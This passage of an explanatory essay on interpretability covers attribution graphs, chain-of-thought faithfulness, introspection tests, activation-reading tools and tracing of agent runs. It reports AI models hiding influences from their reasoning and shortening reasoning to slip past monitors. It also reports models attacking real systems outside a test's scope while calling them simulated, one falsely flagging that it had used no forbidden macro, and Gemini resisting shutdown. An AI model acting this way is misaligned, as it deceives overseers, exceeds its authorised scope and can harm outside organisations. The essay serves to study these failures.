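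The researchers tested this with a two-layer network that takes four yes-or-no inputs. The first layer checks whether the first two inputs differ and whether the last two differ. The second layer checks whether both answers are yes. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced all the network's activity perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. A transcoder trained separately for each layer kept both steps. A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had already made the broader point that a transcoder can give the right outputs through a different mechanism.

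The evidence from language models is less direct. In Gemma-2-2B, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the influence on the output to the first two layers, while graphs from per-layer transcoders spread it fairly evenly across layers. The two also gave different explanations of how the model recites "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and weakening that feature changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such feature and suggested that the model had only memorised the text.

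The researchers acknowledge in their online write-up that nobody knows the true computation in Gemma, so the per-layer version could be wrong. One reader objected that the licence example might be a single missed feature, and the researchers are working on more cases. They suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. Another reader, who had tried something similar on a Qwen model, saw little difference in how features were spread across layers.

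This criticism applies more to missing steps than to steps that appear in a graph. The "Texas" step in the Dallas example came from a cross-layer transcoder, but it passed the test of being swapped with "California". If a graph of the paracetamol message connects "20" and "paracetamol" directly to the mark, with no "overdose" step, the developers could train a probe for "overdose" and test whether changing the representation it finds alters the mark.

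### Why the remainder matters most in unusual cases

Every method described so far leaves something unexplained, such as the error terms in an attribution graph. How much this matters depends on how close the decision was:

| Message | Features favouring "urgent" | Features favouring "routine" | Error terms | Lead | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription query | +1 | −10 | +3 | −6 | routine |
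| Paracetamol overdose | +6 | −5 | −3 | −2 | routine |

In both rows, error terms make up 3/14, or 21%, of the total size of the contributions. For the prescription query, the mark would be "routine" with or without them. For the overdose, the explained part favours "urgent" by 1, so the error terms decide the mark. A developer could correctly report that the graph was 79% complete in both cases, but in the second it wouldn't contain the reason for the decision.

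A traced explanation is more likely to miss part of the cause when the decision is unusual. If a model does something that its usual mechanism wouldn't produce, an account of that mechanism can't fully explain it. Barez and colleagues note that parts of the model outside a circuit may handle edge cases. Transcoders may also represent unusual text badly, as with the scrambled malware request.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, altered single facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but kept the transcoder trained on the original model. They compared two scores for the graphs. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the words to the output without passing through an error term. It is stricter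 because errors accumulate. If 90% of the input is explained at each of five steps, completeness is 90% but the replacement score is only 0.9⁵, or 59%.

For prompts about the altered fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06. Neither score changed much for related facts that the researchers hadn't altered. Editing a model is different from giving it an unusual message, but the result also matters for the clinic. If the developers correct how the model handles paracetamol and keep using the old transcoder, its graphs may become less reliable on paracetamol messages while still appearing reliable on other messages.

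### The minimum to tell an overseer

A nurse doesn't need a Jaccard index. Along with any explanation of the "routine" mark, the developers should tell the nurse at least:

- **What they explained.** An account of this message is different from an account of how the model usually handles such messages. The nurse should also know whether it comes from the model itself or from a replacement.
- **What happened when they tested it in the original model.** For example, "When we strengthened 'overdose', the mark changed to 'urgent', and random changes of the same size had no effect." They should mention whether they checked for backups.
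- **Whether the unexplained part could have changed the mark.** A percentage for the whole graph doesn't answer this.
- **Whether the explanation held up.** They should reword the message, repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings, and report any change in the grounds.
- **Which other explanations still fit.** If nobody has tested the postcode separately, the nurse should know that it might be the real reason.

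If the developers haven't done one of these checks, they should tell the nurse. The explanation can still help the nurse decide what to look for in the message, but it isn't a good enough reason to accept the mark.

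## Explanations in words

The nurse who asks why the model marked the paracetamol message "routine" will probably get a reply in sentences. They might come from the chain of thought the model wrote before choosing the mark, from its answer when somebody asked afterwards how it had decided, or from a separate tool that turned its activations into text. Any of these could produce "The patient has taken a lot of paracetamol but mainly wants help with back pain". The nurse can't tell from the wording which one did, or whether the model weighed those two concepts against each other or merely encoded both.

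### Reasoning written before the answer

Written reasoning can be part of the computation. Each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it, so a model that writes "20 tablets is an overdose" can use that sentence when it chooses the mark. But the model also computes in its activations at every token, and its answer need not depend on the written reasoning.

Researchers can test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so about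 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may differ. In the clinic, the hint could be a northern postcode, and the nurse might read a careful paragraph about symptoms that doesn't mention the postcode.

A chain of thought can also mention a consideration that doesn't decide the outcome. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges with a limited scope. In a group of runs that were more likely to produce violations, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time, yet it still often attacked targets outside it. (It also often suspected that the environment was simulated, which may have affected what it did.)

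OpenAI also measures monitorability, which is how well a second program, the monitor, can detect a model's misbehaviour. It found a "substantial decrease" for Astra when the monitor had to rely on the chain of thought. Even a monitor that also read the model's actions did significantly worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

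One likely reason is that Astra needs to write less. With its reasoning switched off, it could do many more tasks than earlier models. The Institute's tests suggest that the tasks it can manage without a chain of thought may have become about ten times longer. Astra also has more control over what it writes. Forkast, a news site, reports that it scored 60.9% on this, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, and it then occasionally escaped detection.

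These results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning should still leave traces. But a capable model can probably mark a message "urgent" or "routine" without writing any reasoning, since the mark is only one word, and if it does write some, the mark may not depend on it.

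### Comparing the reasoning with a traced circuit

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to catch such mismatches by tracing the model as it reasons. Tracing every token of a long argument would cost too much, so their method is selective:

1. In each sentence of the reasoning, it looks for tokens the model was unsure about. It replaces each one, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the sentence and the model's next predictions change. It keeps the tokens that matter most.
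2. It builds a small attribution graph for those tokens and compresses the graph into a list of numbers.
3. It averages the model's activations over the whole sentence to get a second list, which represents the reasoning as written.
4. It links the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of list, and finds the matching between them that gives the smallest distance:

distance = α × (mismatch between the links) + (1 − α) × (mismatch between the sentences)

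Here α sets how much the links count. A large distance suggests that the written reasoning is unfaithful. The method correctly classified 69% to 78% of cases across four sets of questions, using reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text alone.

The improvement is useful, but it only shows that the detector matches human labels better. Annotators read the reasoning and judged whether it looked like a justification for an answer already chosen, or had steps that didn't follow from one another, but they couldn't see what the model had computed. The researchers then trained the detector to give large distances where the annotators had found a problem, so it could have learned some of the annotators' habits. It also transferred poorly between mathematics and other subjects, mostly scoring less than half as well as a detector trained on the subject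 being tested.

Even with a perfect score of this kind, the nurse would learn only not to trust the written reasoning. Someone would still have to find out what the model had done instead.

### How a model says it adds

When a person asks a model how it reached an answer, the model writes a new text, and it may produce that text by a quite different process from the one that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example in the same study as the Dallas question. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. In the attribution graph, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed that its last digit was 5 from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, these two results gave 95.

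When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It explained the computation, not just the concepts involved, but the explanation was wrong. Checking the sum wouldn't expose the error, because both methods give 95.

The model presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add by predicting the answers to sums. Nothing obvious in training would make its explanations match its method. The same could easily be true of triage, since medical textbooks contain many good reasons for marking a message "urgent", and a model could repeat them without having used them to decide.

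### Noticing an injected concept

A model that gives a false account of one calculation may still have some access to its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such access by adding a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model about it. To represent each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activation on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average for other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

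To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the injected concept, name that concept correctly and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 runs without one, so the successes can't be lucky guesses. The injected directions also didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, so a general push towards saying yes doesn't explain the results.

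The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey injected a concept and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had noticed it. Even in successful runs, the model often added details it may have made up, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model a question closer to what an overseer would ask. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey also added the "bread" direction to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, as a genuine report should. The account was still mistaken, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the concept.

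The models in these experiments reported concepts they encoded, but none of the experiments shows a model correctly describing the steps it took. The experiments also give the nurse little reason to rely on a denial. Claude Opus 4.1 failed to report about four in five concepts that researchers had just put into it, so the clinic's model could have considered an overdose even if it replies that it never did.

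### Translating an activation into a paragraph

A tool that reads activations doesn't have to rely on the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

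loss = |h − reconstruction from the description|²

This uses the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, but with a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of features. Anthropic, where the researchers work, points out that people need training to interpret features and attribution graphs, whereas anybody can read a paragraph.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, they turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers now first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that produced each activation. After full training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French makes little difference, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their meaning rather than on a hidden code.

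The descriptions still contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody has known correct answers against which to check claims about what the model was thinking.

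The researchers could, however, test some of those claims by editing the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line suggested that it planned to finish with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though some of its lines were rather odd.

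Descriptions can also help explain how a model computed its answer. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions at several positions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then gone back to that number. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, where features for "ends in 91" that became active as the model read the problem outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

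Each description covered one activation, so the researchers had to combine them into an explanation themselves, and they needed the graph to test it. For now, these descriptions are probably best used this way, to suggest explanations that other methods can test. They can point to things nobody would have thought to look for, including things missing from the model's own text. In a training run of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the model used a macro that its instructions had forbidden and added a flag stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to a grader whom the flag might mislead, though the model had not mentioned a grader in its text.

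### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a ranked list of words instead of a paragraph. It needs no second language model that might invent things. The researchers measure how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later in the text:

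J = average of (change in final residual stream at position t′ / small change in residual stream at layer L, position t)

Position t′ is the same as t or later. In a single prompt, the fraction is a table of numbers, called a Jacobian, that gives the effect of each number in the earlier stream on each number in the final one. The researchers average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which leaves one table J for each layer. To read an activation h from that layer, they calculate

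readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's rescaling step, and W is the table the model uses to turn the final residual stream into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write.

Averaging across prompts separates a model's general tendency to mention something from effects specific to one sentence. Suppose one direction raises the score of "overdose" by 1 in nearly all of 1,000 prompts. Another raises it by 5 in a single prompt, because of how that sentence ends, and has no effect in the rest. The first direction has an average effect of about 1 and the second only 0.005, so only the first counts as representing "overdose".

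One example closely resembles the clinic's. A user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol and that the pain is gone. At the word "is", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still reading the message, the top words in the readout include "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose is 1,000 mg, they include "safe" and "safely". The nurse could read this list without any training. Like a probe's reading, the list shows what the model encoded but doesn't show whether the model used it.

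The lens can name only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and a concept that takes a whole phrase may not appear at all. The researchers have extended the method to some longer phrases, but expect that others can improve on it. The readout is also a list of words without grammar. If a parent wrote that their child had taken 2 tablets and that they had taken 20 themselves, the list might well contain "child", "parent" and "overdose" without showing who had taken the overdose. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, readouts are mostly meaningless, and the researchers don't know whether this is due to the model or a weakness of the lens.

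In October 2026, Anthropic reported a refinement called the J++ lens. Some positions in the text give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines these using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It still produces one table per layer and a list of words, so it doesn't show who took what.

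### Swapping one concept for another

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the lens, so researchers can exchange one concept for another inside the model. They put the two directions side by side in a table V, work out how much of each is in the activation, and exchange the amounts:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c with its two entries exchanged − c)

V⁺ calculates the amounts, allowing for any overlap between the directions. Suppose "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The activation's first two numbers combine 3 parts "spider" with 1 part "ant". Exchanging the amounts gives 1 part "spider" and 3 parts "ant", so the activation becomes (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third number stays the same because it is unrelated to either word.

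When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

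Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers directly, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had worked out the number. If the "spider" direction contained a little of "8", and the animal swap worked by introducing "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment suggests that the lens picks out the part of a representation that matters most for such questions. The researchers built an ordinary difference-in-means direction for each unstated concept and split it into a part they could assemble from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part made up only 10–15% of the direction's variation, but swapping it alone changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% if they also kept the lens part from changing in response.

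They also suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions of fact were almost unaffected. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, probably because a model that has written "21" doesn't have to hold 21 in its activations. In such cases, the model probably relies on its chain of thought, so the nurse has better reason to take it seriously.

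### What the changed answer shows

The spider experiment is a version of the interchange interventions used to test whether a network follows a given program, in this case "find the animal, then look up its number of legs". A successful swap shows that a later step takes the animal as input and returns the right number for whichever animal it gets. Removing "spider" would show only that the network uses the concept, since the answer might change to anything.

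Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a stronger test, which makes the same swap in several questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the ones for China. This would be hard to explain if the model kept a separate memorised link for each question. But in the full study, only 76 of 192 such swaps across 16 kinds of question gave the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. Most of the failures involved concepts that had barely registered in the lens before the swap, especially number words. The model may handle those concepts some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

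Even a large number of successful swaps would reveal nothing about how the model gets from "spins webs" to "spider" or how it looks up the number of legs. Their results can also fit more than one rule, as in the clinic's "D and T differ" example.

A result for one task may not hold for another, even on the same text. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in each task.

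This complicates checking a decision by asking the model about it. Suppose the clinic's model has marked so many messages in training that it now does so automatically, much as it continues a Spanish text. Replacing "overdose" with "headache" might then change what the model tells the nurse about the message without changing the mark. The developers would have good evidence of how the model produces its explanation, but none of how it chose the mark.

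They therefore need to make the swap while the model is choosing the mark, and measure the lead, because the mark is already "routine". If the lead falls from −2 to −6, the overdose was probably counting towards "urgent" but something else outweighed it. If the lead stays at −2, the model probably encoded the overdose without using it, unless a backup or a poor direction hid the effect.

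## How far tracing reaches in the largest models

The clinic's model gives each message a one-word mark, so its developers know which output to explain. The largest models now often work as agents, which take many steps, using software tools and reading the results before choosing the next step. As of December 2026, researchers can partly trace how a large model reached a single short answer, but not why an agent acted as it did over hours of work.

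### One answer and a whole run

An attribution graph helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 when its tool had returned 492, so tracing works on at least some prompts to a large recent model. But each graph explains only one output, and Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Agent runs are far longer. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which its models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. One transcript contains 1,881 actions. In another, the model used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real. At one graph per token and one expert hour per graph, reading them all would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Automatic labelling at 5 to 60 cents a graph would cost $2,500 to $30,000,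 but Patel and colleagues measured those prices on graphs from a model with only 2 billion parameters. Someone would still have to work out which of the 50,000 graphs mattered.

Joining the graphs together is also difficult, because a model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Suppose the triage model writes a sentence of reasoning before its mark. It has a 60% chance of writing that the patient seems "stable", which leads to "routine", and a 40% chance of writing "unwell", which leads to "urgent". If it writes "stable", a graph of the mark would point to that word, and a graph of the word would show what made it likely. Neither would show that the model would choose "urgent" 40% of the time given the same message. Methods based on gradients have a further problem, because a tiny change in a score either leaves the chosen token unchanged or replaces it with a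 different one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why standard techniques often fail on models that reason at length, and adds that tool calls and repeated exchanges make the algorithm to be explained much more complicated.

Researchers can instead rerun the model many times from the same point, a method called resampling. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, the model recognised that it was inside a real company's system and stopped. When the researchers resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so even a perfect trace of the original run would have explained an uncommon outcome.

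Long runs can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. When that happens, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's researchers asked the model at many points in the run with 1,881 actions whether its actions might affect real systems. It almost never said yes before the second compaction, but just afterwards it did about 40% of the time. A trace of its later behaviour would therefore have to include how the model worded the summary and why.

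Attention gets harder to trace as the text gets longer. Each attention head covers 1,275 pairs of positions in a 50-token message and about 1.25 billion in a 50,000-token text. Each pair of positions also divides into pairs of features. Anthropic's study of how harmful requests changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers is the clearest published explanation of a failure in attention, and it used short questions with two options.

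### Computing and expert time

Training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters takes an estimated 3,800 hours on a high-end chip. Larger models need more chip time, and developers may have to train a new transcoder whenever they change the model. Better transcoders may still leave gaps in the graphs, since Nanda and colleagues see no sign that the approximation error of such dictionaries is going away. They also list backup parts, like those in GPT-2 Small, as an obstacle.

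Few figures exist for how much expert time an investigation takes, apart from the one to two hours for reading an attribution graph. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers needed months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components explained the behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. The study's methods were slower than today's, so it is a poor guide to how long the same work would take now.

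### What the models knew during the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. In July 2026, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

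The researchers therefore wanted to know whether Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real while calling it simulated. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a description in words, and the template lens. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average of the activations that come just before a given word, such as "perhaps", across a large collection of text.

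Both tools detected slight signs of doubt about whether the environment was simulated. In sentences that called it simulated, the template lens picked up words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to the simulation, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the model's own nearby text did not.

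This evidence is weak. Most of what the template lens found also appeared in the control sentences. The autoencoder is known to invent details, so the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often it would produce the same signal by mistake. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

The researchers also looked for signs that the models were inventing reasons to continue. They asked the second model, an unreleased research model, whether it would go ahead if it knew its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 replies but carried on anyway in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder's descriptions consistently mentioned rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signal of rationalisation in replies where the model accepted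 that the target was real and stopped. That comparison may mean little, because it may have used only the 15 replies to this question in which the model stopped. With so few replies, there would be a 48% chance of finding nothing even if rationalisation were just as common there (0.952¹⁵).

A description such as "building a justification for continuing" can also be true of the text without revealing a hidden motive. For example, the description fits any model that is about to continue and is arguing that its environment is simulated.

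All this internal evidence was about concepts the models encoded. It did not include a trace of how a model got from those concepts to an action, or a test of whether changing a concept inside the model would have changed what it did.

### What changing the text showed

The researchers learned more about what drove the models' actions by editing the transcripts and resampling. At one point in Mythos 5's run, they added clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model then said its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns. Its stated view of the environment therefore had little influence on that decision. When the researchers inserted a line explicitly saying that the connection led to the public internet, the model stopped using its original route altogether, though in 22% of reruns it looked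 for a simulated alternative.

| Model | Main question | Internal evidence | Effect of editing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Did it represent the internet as real while calling it simulated? | Slight signs of doubt | Evidence of realism changed what it said much more than what it did |
| Research model | Did it bend its reasoning so that it could continue? | Signs of rationalisation at one point in the run and in a few answers | It stopped in 5.5% of reruns, but in none when the company looked fictitious |
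| Claude Opus 4.7 | Did it think it had permission? | None reported | A notice forbidding access cut the rate of engaging with the real system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction cut it to 0% |

The researchers answered a question about what Opus 4.7 based a decision on without looking inside the model. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the decision, while evidence that access was forbidden made a large one.

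Another experiment found an influence that Mythos 5's reasoning would not have revealed. Researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Its own recent activity apparently weakened the instruction's effect. A trace might explain how this happens inside the model, but an overseer could already use the result, for example by repeating important limits throughout a run.

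Anthropic says it trusts the models' reasoning and their answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less sure about resampling and interpretability. This ranking is a little surprising, since the models' reasoning misled Anthropic in July. Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of those the researchers described as private notes. The comparisons between edited transcripts seem to be the strongest evidence in the assessment, though they don't directly show the model's internal state.

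### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident with the same model, Mythos 5. In nine of the Institute's 43 test runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic and the Institute investigated independently and published their findings on the same day in October.

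In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the Institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated how the model justified its actions by recreating the test in a simulation, reading the model's reasoning and asking it about the scope of its task. These methods need no access to activations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem isn't unique to one developer's training.

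They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the situation is simulated. This is sensible, partly because evaluators can then act without first establishing what the model really believed. Tracing would still help developers find out why the model reasoned so badly, which they need to know to correct it.

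### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda and colleagues announced DeepMind's change in December 2025. They were disappointed by their own and others' progress towards full reverse-engineering, and thought most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter, such as long reasoning by agents. They now choose a practical problem, try the simplest method first and judge it by whether it solves the problem.

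One of their examples is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When the team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They made the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test or how that recognition changed its behaviour.

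The result needs careful interpretation because subtracting a direction can have side effects. Subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without changing its behaviour in the same way. Still, the audit revealed a warning sign that Anthropic's ordinary tests had missed.

DeepMind's team sometimes investigates a model's behaviour without examining its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down before it had finished a set of maths problems, the team read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They told the model that shutdown took priority, and it then always complied. Internal methods would have taken substantial resources on a model of that size, and the team saw no need for them.

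Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One practical reason Lindsey gives is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so developers need ways to monitor activations directly. The other is that developers need to investigate the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey cites both of Anthropic's assessments of cybersecurity incidents as examples of the team's recent work. The team is also continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

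Some researchers worry that this approach will discourage fundamental discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of a theory before inventing it. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. They don't think anyone should abandon it, but they argue that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

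With this change, methods that detect or adjust a concept are likely to improve sooner, because they are already useful and require few resources. But an overseer who wants to know how a model combined the concepts may have to wait longer if fewer people are working on that problem.

### The case that tracing is misguided

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that more work on mechanisms would be worthwhile. They argue that large models, like the weather, are complex systems whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists can predict a storm without following every molecule. People struggle to explain many of their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next, so it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of how a network of comparable complexity reaches its decisions.

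Their argument about compression is more specific. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. A short explanation must therefore leave out most of the unusual cases, which often carry the risks.

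This is a good argument against expecting a short description of a whole model, but it is less convincing as an argument against explaining one decision. The sentence "The mark depended on an old blood test" can be true and useful even if the model's full set of rules would be extremely long. Nobody could rebuild the model from that sentence, so its brevity doesn't suggest that the model is needlessly large. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because traces tend to be least complete there.

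Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor track record. One early method was meant to highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on, but its results barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. They call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

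The later audit of Sonnet 4.5 fits their recommendation well, since it used a direction across many neurons rather than circuits. It also suggests that work on a model's internals can have real benefits. But representation engineering mostly reads and changes concepts. It would help the clinic detect "overdose" or make the model respond to it more strongly, but the nurse still wouldn't know what had outweighed it.

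### Whether networks are more legible than they look

Other researchers are more hopeful about reading networks in detail. Leo Gao has argued for the ambitious aim of understanding networks fully from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* contrasts his position with Nanda's pragmatic one. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that networks are far more legible than most researchers believe.

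Part of Cammarata's case is the proposal, mentioned earlier, that the meanings a neuron seems to mix are often related. For example, a neuron might respond to messages about taking 20 paracetamol and about a toddler who has swallowed a battery. Both describe swallowing something dangerous, so the neuron could have one meaning even if an observer saw two. If many neurons are like this, researchers could interpret them directly and might not need to train a separate dictionary.

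The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues traced give this view some support, though a fairly complete circuit still had hundreds of neurons. Researchers also risk finding a common theme in almost anything after the fact. A fair test would be to write down a neuron's proposed theme and check whether it predicts the neuron's activity on new texts, including moderate activity, better than a list of separate meanings does.

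The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with it. The proposal may therefore attract money, but this interest isn't evidence that it is right.

### Training a model to be traceable

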